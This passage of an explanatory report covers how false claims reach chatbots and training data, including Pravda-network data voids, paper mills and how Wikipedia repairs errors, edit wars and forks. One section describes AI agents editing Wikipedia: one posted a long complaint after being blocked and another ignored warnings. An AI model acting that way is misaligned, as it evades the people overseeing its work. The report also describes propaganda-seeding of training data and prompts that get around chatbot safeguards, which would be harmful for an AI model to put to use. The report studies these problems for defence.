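A third of NewsGuard's prompts imitated a propagandist who wanted help writing false material, sometimes with instructions for getting around a chatbot's safeguards. Those prompts are a fair test of misuse, but they inflate estimates of how often ordinary users see false claims. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat urging caution. Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of grouping claims that chatbots repeated with claims that they flagged as disinformation. That seems too harsh, since NewsGuard's published scoring rules count a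 clear rebuttal as a debunk. Their complaint that NewsGuard did not release its full set of prompts is stronger.

The choice of claims can explain only part of the gap. Alyukov and colleagues took five of their 13 questions from NewsGuard's report, which gave them 160 answers to those questions. Only 21 of all their answers supported a false claim. Even if all 21 had been among the 160, the rate would have been 13%, far below 33%. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the stricter scoring, the propagandist prompts and the six other chatbots that NewsGuard tested. NewsGuard did not publish results for each chatbot, so it isn't possible to say how much each factor contributed.

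Both numbers are rough because they come from only 13 questions. Asking each question 32 times shows how consistent the answers are, but it doesn't add to the number of questions tested.

### The data void explanation

Alyukov and colleagues asked about three broad claims on the war that reputable media had widely debunked, five very specific claims that appeared only in Pravda stories, and the five claims from NewsGuard, which were also specific. All 34 links to the network appeared in answers about the specific claims, and none in the 96 answers about the widely debunked ones.

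They conclude that chatbots cite Pravda pages because of data voids, where a search turns up nothing better. If they are right, the remedy is to publish reliable text on neglected subjects rather than hunt for foreign manipulation.

This explains the links well, but it explains little about training. The links in an answer come from a live search, so counting them can't show what a model learned from its corpus. Both explanations can also be true. Alyukov and colleagues argue that a network deliberately exploiting data voids would concentrate on niche subjects, whereas Pravda copies everything. But when an extra article costs almost nothing, copying everything also puts the network in every void, including ones that nobody planned for.

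Propagandists can also create voids. Lawfare describes false stories that President Zelensky had used stolen Western aid to buy particular luxury properties, including a named Tuscan villa and a named superyacht. Few other pages connect those names with Zelensky, so a search for both mostly finds the propaganda. To fill the gap, a fact-checker has to write about a purchase that never happened, and may have to do so again for each new false story.

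Later audits fit this pattern. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index chose claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream media ignored, such as the capture of a Ukrainian village that Russia had not taken. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the claims in 70% of answers and Mistral Large in 71%. Many of those answers named the source or added doubts. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all answers, and Mistral in about 34%.

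Chatbots do much better when researchers ask about better-known events. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran, and the chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. They left falsehoods unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did, although the AI summaries above search results did so more often than the links. *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) used an automated method to generate many more questions and found substantially lower rates of propaganda than the small audits had suggested, especially for ordinary searches about Ukraine.

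The percentage reported in one of these audits therefore depends mostly on the questions used. The samples can also be small. Marchl and colleagues reported a sharp rise in Claude's errors on pro-Kremlin claims in April 2026, when it repeated false claims in three of 20 answers (15%) to typical users.

Blocking the sites reduces links to them more than it reduces false answers. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers whose search results included them fell from 30 of 34 to one. But about as many answers agreed with the false claim as before (10 of 34 in one condition and 13 in the other). The claims also exist on other sites, since Pravda copied them from other sources. According to The Decoder, Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025 but then cited the network's posts on the Russian social platform VK. However, Alyukov and colleagues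 were still getting Pravda links from Copilot in late April.

Marc Faddoul, director of the nonprofit AI Forensics, told NewsGuard that articles exposing the Pravda network could push its sites up in search results, because ranking systems count links even from pages that warn about a site. Journalists can avoid this by naming a site without linking to it.

### Pravda pages in the crawl

There is less evidence about training. In its audit of Common Crawl, DFRLab found 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site's owners had made copying easy by publishing a sitemap, a list of page addresses for crawlers, and pointing crawlers to it. DFRLab also thinks the crawler began to rate the domain more highly. Even so, the site was adding pages much faster than the crawler copied them.

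Other operations did worse for reasons that had little to do with their claims. The crawler couldn't read most of Glassbridge's script-loaded pages. Doppelgänger's pages reached the archive, but DFRLab found no trace of them when it tested Meta's model.

DFRLab's evidence doesn't justify its claim that the Pravda pages will "almost certainly" skew future models. Most of the pages appeared after the training cutoff of the model it tested, so it couldn't check whether any model had learned from them. A rough calculation also suggests that too few of the pages may reach training to have that effect. About 1.2% of the crawled pages ended up in Olmo 3's pretraining data. At that rate, about 500 of the 40,000 Pravda pages would be included. NewsGuard had counted 207 false claims from the network by March 2025. If the 500 pages were spread evenly across those claims, each claim would appear in two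 or three documents, far fewer than the 2,000 to 10,000 it usually takes to change a model's belief.

In practice, the pages won't be spread evenly across claims, and some claims may appear on hundreds of pages with no competing pages. DFRLab points out that languages with less text on the web are also more exposed. But removing near-copies should cut more from a network of copied articles than from most sites.

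A government that controls its country's ordinary media can get its text into AI training data without a network of fake sites. *State media control influences large language models*, published in Nature in 2026, found text scripted by the Chinese state in training datasets. It also found that models give more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less media freedom. The second finding is only a correlation, but state media could plausibly influence the answers through training data. This would cost the government nothing extra, because it already pays for the newspapers.

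### Paper mills

Some of the most persuasive false text appears in scientific journals. Paper mills are businesses that produce fabricated or worthless research papers and sell places on the author list to researchers who need publications to get a job, a degree or a promotion. The mill gets paid even if nobody reads the paper. The text then enters the web under a journal's name, so quality filters are likely to rate it highly.

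Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025) reported in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing rapidly* that the number of suspected paper-mill articles was doubling every 1.5 years, while the number of retractions was doubling every 3.3 years. The scientific literature as a whole takes about 15 years to double.

If those rates held for six years, suspect papers would multiply by 16 and retractions by about 3.5. If journals began by retracting one suspect paper for every four that appeared, they would be retracting about one for every 18 by the end. The comparison isn't exact, since journals also retract papers for honest errors, and some of the growth in suspect papers may reflect better detection. Retractions also lag by years, because a journal has to investigate and give the authors a chance to reply. In the cost ratio, this process is the expense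 of settling a disagreement, which can be high even when an outsider spotted the fraud in an afternoon.

A few people handle some of this trade, just as a few banks handled the spammers' payments. Richardson and colleagues identified 45 editors at the journal PLOS ONE who had handled 1.3% of all its papers but about 30% of the retracted ones. Some of these editors may have been careless or unlucky rather than corrupt. Even so, a publisher would find far more bad papers per hour by rechecking theirs first than by sampling the whole journal.

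## How quickly does Wikipedia repair errors, and who does the work?

Claims from paper mills, content farms and pranksters appear in Wikipedia because almost anyone can edit it. Unpaid volunteers, and programs that some of them wrote, do nearly all the repair. Wikipedia keeps every version of every page with the time of each change, so researchers can measure how long an error lasted, which is rarely possible elsewhere on the web, and their measurements range from two minutes to more than 16 years.

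### Filters, bots, patrollers and readers

An edit filter makes the first check, before an edit appears. It compares the new text with conditions that volunteers have written, and it can log a suspicious edit or stop it.

On English Wikipedia, a bot called ClueBot NG then examines the edits that get through. Its 2007 predecessor used simple rules to recognise vandalism, but ClueBot NG, which started in 2010, uses a neural network trained on edits that people had labelled as vandalism or honest work. The network scores each new edit, and the bot reverts those that score above a threshold, restoring the earlier version of the page. The bot cannot check facts, and it leaves doubtful cases to people because a lower threshold would catch more vandalism but also undo more honest edits.

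Some of those people, called patrollers, watch a running list of recent changes, often with software that flags suspicious edits and lets them revert each one with a click. One patroller wrote in the online magazine Input that most vandalism is obvious, such as teenagers adding themselves to their school's list of notable alumni. Whatever the patrollers miss stays on the page until a reader notices and fixes it.

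The best evidence of what the bot ClueBot NG contributes comes from four outages in the first half of 2011, each lasting days or weeks. Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, found that damaging edits took almost twice as long to revert while the bot was down. People reverted a smaller share of these edits during the outages, but eventually reverted the rest.

Vandals presumably didn't know when the bot would fail, so the outages work much like an experiment. For a few weeks, at 2011 volumes, people could do the bot's work, but more slowly. The outages were too short to show whether people would have kept it up for a year.

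### Fibs about philosophers

In 2004 Alexander Halavais, an assistant professor, added subtle errors to Wikipedia, such as the claim that the abolitionist Frederick Douglass had lived in Syracuse, New York, for four years. He expected them to last, but according to Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick*, volunteers removed all of them within three hours and told him off for making things up.

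Three years later, the philosopher Magnus got a less favorable result when he tested how often volunteers quickly correct small false changes (*Early response to false claims in Wikipedia*, 2008). In November and December 2007, he added invented sentences to articles, nearly all on famous philosophers, and tracked each sentence for about two days. His record of the test, *Fibs in the Wikipedia*, lists 36 invented sentences. Volunteers reverted 15, six of them within an hour, and flagged three as doubtful. The other 18 remained.

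Patrollers found some of the fibs by checking other edits from the same internet address. Three times, somebody who had reverted one fib went on to revert two more. Patrollers would probably have caught fewer if each fib had come from a different address. If those six extra fibs had survived, volunteers would have fixed or flagged 33% of the total instead of 50%. Halavais's errors could all have been corrected for the same reason, if he made them from one account.

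A claim's absurdity mattered less than one might expect. Somebody removed a sober-sounding sentence about Michel Foucault's paintings after three minutes, but the claim that J. M. E. McTaggart owned the sword that cut off Tycho Brahe's nose went untouched.

The patrollers' reasons for removing claims help to explain their speed. The one who removed the Foucault sentence sent a standard warning about adding content without a reliable source, and another removed a claim about Heidegger as trivial. Neither had to establish that the claim was false. Wikipedia's rule that claims need sources puts the burden of proof on whoever adds a claim, so patrollers have to do almost none of the verification that makes most corrections laborious. A false claim with a respectable footnote is much harder to remove, and trying to remove it may lead editors to revert each other repeatedly.

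Magnus repeated the test 15 years later and reported "surprisingly similar results" in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* (2023). He calls the original method crude, so the similarity may be partly luck. But ClueBot NG had been running for more than a decade by then, and if it caught many plausible fibs, the second result should have been clearly better than the first.

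Tests like these show false statements to real readers and use volunteers' time without their consent. That is hard to justify when researchers can study errors that others have already made.

### Hoax articles

Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, studied 21,218 English Wikipedia articles about people, places and events that never existed. Volunteers check new articles in a process called patrol, and they checked 80% of new articles within an hour. Each of the 21,218 had gone through patrol before an editor flagged it as a hoax and the community deleted it. Kumar and colleagues measured the time from patrol to flag.

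| Time since patrol | Share of the hoaxes that editors had flagged |
| --- | --- |
| One hour | 90% |
| One day | 92% |
| One week | 94% |
| One month | 96% |
| One year | about 99% |

When editors catch a hoax, they nearly always do so in the first hour. A hoax that lasted a day had a 50% chance of lasting another month and an 18% chance of lasting another year. About 200 articles, or 1% of the hoaxes, lasted more than a year. One long-lived hoax, on an invented "Bicholim conflict", held "good article" status, a mark of quality that editors award, for five years.

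These figures make Wikipedia look better than it is, because they cover only the hoaxes that somebody caught. When Kumar and colleagues ran their own detection software over Wikipedia's history, they found others that nobody had noticed. The figures also leave out false facts in otherwise accurate articles, because Wikipedia has no way to tag a single fact as a hoax.

A single false claim can be very hard to remove. In July 2008 a 17-year-old student wrote in the article on the coati, a South American mammal, that it was also known as the "Brazilian aardvark". According to Wikipedia, the nickname lasted six years and spread to hundreds of websites, several newspapers and some university-press books. Wikipedia then cited one of the newspapers as its source for the nickname, so a volunteer who checked the footnote would have found support for the claim.

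Kumar and colleagues also tested whether people can recognise a hoax by reading it. They showed people pairs of articles, one real and one invented, and didn't let them search the web. People picked out the hoax 66% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and they tended to trust articles that looked well formatted. A program identified the hoax in 86% of the same pairs, using evidence from outside the article, such as how often other articles had already mentioned the subject and what else the creator had edited.

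When Kumar and colleagues trained the program on an article's appearance alone, it did no better than chance. This suggests that quality filters, which also judge mostly by form, may perform poorly too.

### Citations of retracted papers

The slowest measured repairs involve claims that seemed well sourced. When a journal retracts a paper, the Wikipedia articles that cite it stay the same until somebody edits them. In *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2026) used Retraction Watch's database to find 1,181 citations of retracted papers on English Wikipedia.

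For 28.4% of the citations of retracted papers, the Wikipedia article mentioned the retraction from the start. The other 71.6%, or 845 citations, needed repair. Editors had added 608 of them before the retraction and 237 after it without a warning. By October 2024, editors had removed 464 of the 845 and added a warning to 103, leaving 278 unchanged.

The median time to repair a citation was 1,344 days, or about three years and eight months. Shi and colleagues counted unrepaired citations as lasting at least until the study ended. Leaving them out would have made repairs look much faster. The median was 228 days in the physical sciences, 724 in the social sciences, 1,846 in the health sciences and 2,720 in the life sciences.

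The delay is less alarming than it sounds, partly because a retracted paper isn't always wrong. Journals also retract papers for plagiarism or authorship disputes, and only about half of the retractions in the sample were for fraud or error. In addition, Shi and colleagues counted a citation as repaired only if editors removed it or put a warning in the main text. They didn't count warnings in the reference list, although some readers would see them.

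A program, RetractionBot, adds warnings of this kind to the references. Editors repaired flagged citations at 2.34 times the rate of comparable unflagged ones. This doesn't prove that the flags caused the repairs. But a citation can be flagged only if it is still unrepaired when the bot reaches it, so Shi and colleagues avoided bias by counting each citation as unflagged until that day.

The number of people who had edited a page made no measurable difference. Editors were slower to deal with papers that other scientists had cited often, perhaps because they hesitated to challenge them.

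If each of the 278 leftover citations took an hour to fix, one person could finish in seven weeks. It is harder to get news of each retraction to somebody who is willing and able to change the article. A bot with a current list of retractions does much of that very cheaply, but only because journals and Retraction Watch have already found and verified the problems. No such list exists for most errors, though AI tools that search Wikipedia for mistakes could begin to supply one.

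### What a snapshot catches

On average, the number of errors in a Wikipedia snapshot equals the number of new errors per day multiplied by the number of days each one lasts.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that vandals make 1,000 obvious changes a day that each last ten minutes, and that people add one plausible error a day that lasts 1,000 days. A snapshot of Wikipedia would then contain about seven of the obvious changes and about 1,000 of the plausible errors.

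Obvious vandalism is therefore probably a small part of the falsehood that a model learns from Wikipedia, however common it is, because bots and patrollers mostly remove it within minutes. Removing it twice as fast would keep three or four errors out of the example corpus, while halving the time that plausible errors last would keep out 500. But a plausible error stays until someone who knows better happens to read it, and adding more editors doesn't reliably make that happen sooner, at least if other errors behave like citations of retracted papers.

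### The volunteers

English Wikipedia has roughly 40,000 active editors, defined as people who make at least five edits a month. Nobody records their hours, but we can estimate a rough minimum. Five edits a month each comes to 2.4 million edits a year. At an assumed five minutes per edit, that is 200,000 hours, or about 100 full-time jobs.

The true figure is surely much higher, because the busiest editors do far more than the minimum, and editors also spend time reading sources and arguing on discussion pages. If active editors average an hour a week, they work about two million hours a year in total, equivalent to 1,000 full-time jobs, though only part of that work is repair.

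The number of editors began to fall in 2007, and quality control is part of the reason. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (Zhou, Chen and Budak, 2026) cites earlier research in which newcomers were less likely to stay after an experienced editor reverted their work, even when the revert was justified. A quick revert can therefore drive away a future volunteer, and measures of repair time don't include that loss.

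Getting newcomers to edit also takes volunteers' time. English Wikipedia assigns every new account a volunteer mentor. Over five years, newcomers sent 42,316 questions to 450 mentors, and about a quarter got no reply. Zhou and colleagues estimate that a reply raised the share of newcomers who edited an article in the following two weeks by 1.8 percentage points, from about 20% to 22%. At that rate, mentors must send about 56 replies to gain one more newcomer who edits an article at least once in those two weeks.

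Readers catch errors that editors miss, and some become editors themselves, but Wikipedia is also losing readers. Visitor numbers fell by 8% in 2025, which the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs the site, attributes to generative AI and social media. Someone who sees a Wikipedia error in a chatbot's answer cannot correct it there.

### Text from language models

Text generated by language models adds to the volunteers' work. Patrollers can't dismiss it as unsourced, because it often has footnotes. Princeton researchers estimated that people had used AI to create about 5% of roughly 3,000 new English Wikipedia articles from August 2024.

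Ellia Lebleu co-founded WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of volunteers that has looked for AI-generated text on Wikipedia since 2023. Lebleu says one common problem is a footnote to a real source that the article misdescribes. *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026) describes an article on the beetle *Estola albosignata* whose machine-written passages cited real works in German and French, but the French one was about a different creature. To find such an error, a volunteer has to open each source and, in this case, read two foreign languages. If an article has ten footnotes and each takes five minutes to check, the volunteer spends 50 minutes checking text that may have taken its author one minute to produce.

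In August 2025, English Wikipedia's editors allowed administrators to delete some AI-written articles without the usual discussion, which can take a week. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* quotes the argument for the change, that volunteers need to delete bogus text as quickly as others can generate it. The rule covers articles with plain signs of machine writing, such as a leftover "Here is your Wikipedia article on". A high score from AI-detection software isn't enough, because human writing sometimes scores high too.

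On 20 March 2026 the editors barred the use of language models to generate or rewrite articles. The old guideline had barred only using them to write new articles from scratch (Adair 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). The vote was 40 to 2 (Information Age, *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles*). An editor quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* said that a growing number of reports about AI text had been overwhelming editors. Editors may still ask a model to suggest improvements to their own prose, and they may use machine translation from other language editions.

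A month earlier, German editors passed an even stricter ban that also covers discussion pages. They were more divided, voting 208 to 108, according to The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content*.

The English ban lets editors remove a fluent paragraph with ten footnotes by making a good case that a model wrote it. Before, they often had to show that the paragraph was wrong, which usually took longer. The ban doesn't make machine-written text any easier to spot, and under it editors also remove accurate text and probably some human writing that looks machine-made.

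Software does some of the enforcement. An edit filter has checked for signs of AI text since December 2025, and another has checked for citations that came from a chatbot since September 2026. The editing page now warns people who paste in text containing a chatbot's hidden data. These tools should stop careless people, who may well be the majority, but anyone can clean up the text first.

Machine-written falsehoods also enter Wikipedia through the sources that human editors cite. *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (November 2026), from the French research-information service LaLIST, reported that Wikipedia had found more than 30,000 references to 2,187 news sites that the French outlet Next had identified as largely AI-generated. At five minutes each, checking those references would take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. As with the retracted papers, a list compiled by somebody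 else made the references easy to find, but volunteers still had to read them.

Some of the new editors are AI agents, programs that act online by themselves. In March 2026 one wrote several articles under the name TomWikiAssist. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* recounts how patrollers recognised the style, the account confirmed that an AI agent was running it, and an editor blocked it. The agent then posted a long complaint about the editors' conduct, which gave them more to read and deal with. Later that month editors reported a second suspected agent that had ignored warnings, and it was also blocked.

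One editor argued that anyone in the discussion could run such an agent undetected. Both accounts wrote in a style that patrollers already knew, so the two cases can't be used to estimate how many better-disguised agents are editing.

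## What do Wikipedia's edit wars show about the cost of contested facts?

Most errors on Wikipedia never return once someone removes them, because nobody cares enough to put them back. But at least two people care about a contested claim, and each can restore their own version with a click. Wikipedians call it an edit war when editors repeatedly undo each other's changes to a page.

A revert takes no more effort than the edit it undoes, so neither side can win by working more efficiently. An edit war ends when one side gives up, is outnumbered or is stopped by a rule. The best-known such rule on Wikipedia limits an editor to three reverts on a page in 24 hours. Two allies can therefore make six reverts a day against a lone opponent's three, and can usually keep their version on the page whether or not it is true.

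Editors can instead discuss changes on the article's talk page. But a claim there takes one sentence to make, and showing that the source doesn't support it takes perhaps an hour in a library. In the cost ratio, this work counts as part of settling the disagreement.

### Scoring a war

Counting reverts is a poor way to find edit wars, because editors also revert vandalism. Yasseri, Sumi and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamics of conflicts in Wikipedia*, counted only mutual reverts, in which two editors have each undone the other's work. They gave more weight to a pair if both editors were experienced, since vandals rarely last long enough to make many edits. Their controversy score for an article is

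M = E × (sum, over all pairs with mutual reverts, of the smaller of the two editors' edit counts)

E is the number of editors who have taken part in a mutual revert, and an editor's edit count is the number of edits they have made to that article. The sum leaves out the pair with the largest value so that a feud between two editors isn't mistaken for a general dispute.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla disagree about where a river begins, and Dan keeps adding a joke. Ana has exchanged reverts with each of the other three.

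| Pair | Edits to the article | Smaller number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana and Ben | 40 and 30 | 30 (left out as the largest) |
| Ana and Carla | 40 and 12 | 12 |
| Ana and Dan | 40 and 2 | 2 |

Four editors are involved, so M = 4 × (12 + 2) = 56. If Dan had been a serious editor with 20 edits, the score would have been 4 × (12 + 20) = 128.

*The dynamic nature of conflict in Wikipedia* (Gandica, Sampaio dos Aidos and Carvalho, 2018) points out a flaw in the score, which can keep rising after a conflict ends. If Carla makes peace with Ana and then adds ten useful edits, M rises from 56 to 96. The paper proposes counting the reverts between each pair of editors instead, a count that stops rising when the reverts stop. Of the 100 articles that rank highest on each measure, 80 are the same.

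### Few wars and few fighters

Yasseri and colleagues applied their score to the 3.2 million articles in English Wikipedia as of January 2010. About 12,000 of them, or 0.4%, scored above 1,000, their threshold for calling an article controversial. Fewer than 100 scored above a million.

In most articles, five or fewer pairs of editors accounted for nearly all of the score. The exceptions were heavily edited articles whose edit wars never ended, where new editors kept replacing those who left.

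In many disputes, editors reached a lasting consensus, as they did after a fierce start on the article about the Muhammad cartoons in the Danish newspaper *Jyllands-Posten*. Other articles, such as the one on Iran, alternated between edit wars and calm because new events or new editors reopened old questions. In a sample of 44 such articles on fairly solid facts, an average of 1,300 edits separated one war from the next. In a small number of articles, including those on anarchism and Barack Obama, editors did not reach even a temporary consensus.

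An endless edit war can put false text into the data of anyone who trains a model on a snapshot of Wikipedia. If a true version and a false version of a page are each live half the time, the snapshot has an even chance of containing the false one. The people who make the snapshot cannot easily tell which version they got.

Yasseri and colleagues also read some of the arguments on talk pages. They concluded that debates were rarely settled on their merits and usually ended because of outside intervention, exhaustion or one group's superior numbers, though they call this part of their work preliminary. An earlier study by Kittur and Kraut (2010), as summarised in AcaWiki's *Beyond Wikipedia*, is more hopeful. It found that discussion seemed to become more effective at managing conflict as a wiki grew.

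### Why big crowds argue more

Editors who spend time arguing have less time to write. In a scheme that appears in a talk by Riedl (2012), Kittur, Suh and colleagues distinguished direct work, which readers can use at once, from indirect work, such as coordination and conflict, and from maintenance, such as reverting vandalism. Suh, Convertino and colleagues found signs that as Wikipedia's growth slowed, overhead increased and editors became more resistant to new edits.

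Yoon, Yang and colleagues (2024) measured how this overhead depends on the size of the crowd in *What makes Individual I's a Collective We*. They compared articles with different numbers of contributors and fitted a power law to each kind of activity. For an article with ten times as many contributors, the fitted exponents imply roughly:

| Activity | Exponent | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edits | 1.0 | 10 times |
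| Reverts | 1.3 | 20 times |
| Length of the talk page | 1.3 | 20 times |
| Administrators' edits | 0.9 | 8 times |
| Bots' edits | 0.7 | 5 times |

Reverts grow faster than edits as an article gains contributors, so they take up an increasing share of the work. The fitted curves give about seven reverts for every 100 edits in an article with 100 contributors, 14 with 1,000 and 29 with 10,000. The curves cross at about 642,000 contributors, where there would be one revert for every edit. No article is close to that size. The largest, on George W. Bush, is nearer the size at which editors revert one edit in three.

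Some of this increase comes from vandalism rather than disagreement, because the calculation includes reverts of vandalism and famous subjects attract vandals as well as contributors. The comparison is also between different articles, so it doesn't prove that adding people to a quiet article would start an edit war.

Even so, the gap between discussion and supervision is large enough to matter. Yoon and colleagues suggest that administrators and bots deal with clusters of contributors instead of every pair who disagree, so their work grows more slowly. That would mean settling disputes by discussion takes more and more effort per contributor, while settling them by authority might not. Relying on authority would also make an article's accuracy depend on a few people with power.

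### The people who still turn up

Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026) followed this work on English Wikipedia from 2001 to July 2025. Activity peaked around 2007 and has since fallen everywhere, though by different amounts. The last column is a rough calculation from the other two.

| Type of page | Fall in monthly edits | Fall in monthly editors | Edits per editor, compared with the peak |
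| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Articles | 55% | 69% | 1.4 times |
| Article talk pages | 45% | 75% | 2.2 times |
| Messages between editors | 77% | 73% | 0.9 times |
| Policy and project pages | 68% | 70% | 1.1 times |
| Discussion of those pages | 78% | 78% | 1.0 times |

A quarter as many people discuss individual articles as once did, and each makes about twice as many edits. Discussion of policy has shrunk much more, from about 7% of active editors at its height to 0.8% in June 2025.

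Reeves and colleagues conclude that a shrinking core of editors is doing a growing share of the coordination, particularly in governance. Their data support this better for article talk pages than for governance. On policy pages, the number of edits fell along with the number of editors, so the amount of governance work seems to have declined too. These were also the only pages where the busiest 1% did not increase their share.

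That could be harmless if Wikipedia's rules are mature and need less debate. But new problems still need new rules, and only a few people might write them. About one in 1,000 of English Wikipedia's active editors took part in the March 2026 vote, which barred AI-written articles by 40 to 2.

When ChatGPT came out, edits to Wikipedia's policy pages dropped by 22% relative to article edits, and edits to the discussions about those pages by 25%. Reeves and colleagues found no lasting change in the trend after this drop and can't say what caused it. They warn that the remaining core editors could burn out, or leave and take their experience with them.

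### An edition whose administrators took sides

Croatian Wikipedia shows what can go wrong when a few people settle every dispute. From at least 2011 until 2020, a small group of administrators filled it with far-right bias and disinformation and reverted, banned or blocked editors who objected. One result was its article on Jasenovac, where Croatia's fascist regime murdered prisoners during the Second World War. From 2017 to 2020, the article called Jasenovac a "collection and labor camp", according to *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023). The English, German, French and Spanish editions correctly called it a concentration and extermination camp.

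It would be natural to blame a shortage of editors, but the numbers for four editions in closely related languages don't fit that explanation.

| Edition | Articles | Active editors per month | Articles per active editor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serbian | 662,000 | 318 | 2,100 |
| Croatian | 213,000 | 181 | 1,200 |
| Bosnian | 90,000 | 44 | 2,000 |
| Serbo-Croatian | 457,000 | 40 | 11,400 |

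The Croatian edition had the most editors for its size, and it was the only one of the four where a faction took over the administration completely. The editor counts are averages from 2016 onwards, so there may have been a shortage when the takeover began. But the counts suggest that recruiting more volunteers is not enough if administrators can block them.

Kharazian and colleagues interviewed members of the Croatian and Serbian Wikipedia communities to find out why the Croatian edition was taken over and the Serbian one wasn't. They point to a combination of three conditions. Croatian Wikipedia was an attractive target, its early leadership was slow to open up to others, and its members preferred personal, informal arrangements to formal ones. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on interviews about two editions, and nobody has tested it on more.

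Someone who plants a falsehood on a normal page can expect it to be reverted, but on a captured page administrators protect the falsehood and may ban whoever corrects it. The falsehood's chance of survival, s in the cost ratio, then approaches one, and settling the disagreement can take more time and effort than any single volunteer can give.

Editors also complained to the wider Wikimedia community, which discussed the problem for years. The Signpost (2021), Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, reported that an assessment for the Wikimedia Foundation later found that this route had evidently failed and that no adequate alternative existed. By 2020, many of the administrators had lost their positions, largely because of volunteers' efforts. The Community Data Science Collective's *A new paper on the risk of nationalist governance capture* calls the edition an outlier and the problem largely fixed.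 But a snapshot taken during the captured years still contains the old text.

### Copying the encyclopedia instead of arguing

Anyone may copy Wikipedia and change the copy without having to argue with Wikipedia's editors. In June 2023 Vladimir Medeyko, a former director of Wikimedia Russia, launched Ruwiki, a copy (or "fork") of Russian Wikipedia that editors adapt to Russian law.

Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork*, compared 1.9 million articles in the fork, Ruwiki, with the originals. Ruwiki's editors had changed only 33,664 of them, or 1.75%, but those articles received 14.2% of Russian Wikipedia's page views. About 44% of the changes concerned the war in Ukraine. For example, editors listed occupied towns as part of Russia, removed the words "invasion" and "war", or softened descriptions of sanctions. The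 changed articles had almost twice the revert rate of the others on Russian Wikipedia, so people were probably already fighting over many of them.

Changing all 33,664 articles would take one person about three years of full-time work, assuming ten minutes per article. The real effort may have been smaller because some changes were automatic, such as adding legal labels to articles on medicines. In return, the fork's owners get an encyclopedia that is about 98% ordinary, accurate-looking Wikipedia text, with no opponents to revert the rest.

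Ruwiki may also have paid editors. On Ruwiki, 53% of edits were made on weekdays between 8:00 and 17:00 UTC, compared with 40% on Russian Wikipedia, and there was little activity at weekends. Trokhymovych and colleagues suggest paid staff as a possible explanation, but note that the difference could also arise because Russian Wikipedia's volunteers live in more time zones.

Medeyko has announced a plan to train language models on Ruwiki, and developers elsewhere could also collect it in a web crawl. Removing near-copies from a corpus should delete many of the duplicated articles, but a substantially changed article is more likely to count as a separate document and stay in.

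### Partisans and paid editors

People with a strong interest in one page can outlast volunteers who have millions of pages to look after. Stanford's *Inauthentic Editing* (2021) examined edits to the pages of two party leaders, John Horgan and Andrew Wilkinson, before British Columbia's October 2020 election. One editor, a father who had sued Horgan's government over its school reopening plan, kept adding a controversies section to Horgan's page, but five other editors reverted him and none of the contentious additions survived.

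Those editors weren't watching Wilkinson's page, where his critics and supporters fought. A critic quoted a 2001 newspaper as calling one of Wilkinson's past jobs an "obscene patronage appointment". A supporter replaced the quotation with praise and kept the same footnote. The newspaper isn't online, so a volunteer would have had to find a printed copy to check which version, if either, was right. The supporter also deleted the words "failed to" from a sentence about Wilkinson's remarks on renters, which reversed its meaning, and described the edit as adding a citation.

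An administrator stopped the edit war by locking the page until 1 November, a week after the election. The lock took little time or effort, but it preserved the text as it stood, including the unverified insult in the introduction. Each leader's page got more than 1,400 views a day during the campaign. Stanford still concludes that Wikipedia largely works, because volunteers and bots removed blatant vandalism quickly and moderated many partisan edits.

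Paid editors have an even greater advantage in persistence. Suppose a politician pays a consultant $100 an hour to defend a flattering paragraph, and the argument takes ten hours. The consultant earns $1,000, while a volunteer on the other side spends ten hours unpaid. Wikipedia requires editors to disclose any payment for their work on a page. Volunteers can use these disclosures to decide which edits to check, but they can't easily distinguish a consultant who ignores the rule from an enthusiastic supporter.

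### Do disputes improve articles?

Edit wars may improve articles, so stopping them as early as possible may not be the best policy. Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues studied about 230,000 English articles on politics, social issues and science in *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (2017). They estimated each editor's politics from how much text the editor had added to pages on American conservatism and on American liberalism. Articles with editors from both sides tended to be of higher quality than those with politically similar editors.

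For political articles, a one-unit increase in polarization multiplied the odds of a higher quality grade by almost 19. One unit is the entire scale, from a team in full agreement to one split evenly between the two extremes. The variance among all editors of political articles was only 0.04, and an increase in polarization of that size would raise the odds by about 12% for political articles and about 3% for the other two subjects.

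A machine-learning model graded each article's quality from its content but couldn't check whether that content was true. Good articles may also attract editors from both camps, which would produce the same pattern even if disagreement had no benefit. The measure of editors' politics is also noisy, since it had a correlation of only 0.35 with the party allegiance that 28 editors reported in a survey.

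The talk pages offer some evidence that disagreement helps. The most polarized teams discussed a slightly narrower range of subjects than the least polarized teams, but with a much wider vocabulary. They also argued at greater length, cited Wikipedia's policies more often and had fewer abusive outbursts. Debating under shared rules, as they did, is quite different from repeatedly undoing each other's edits.

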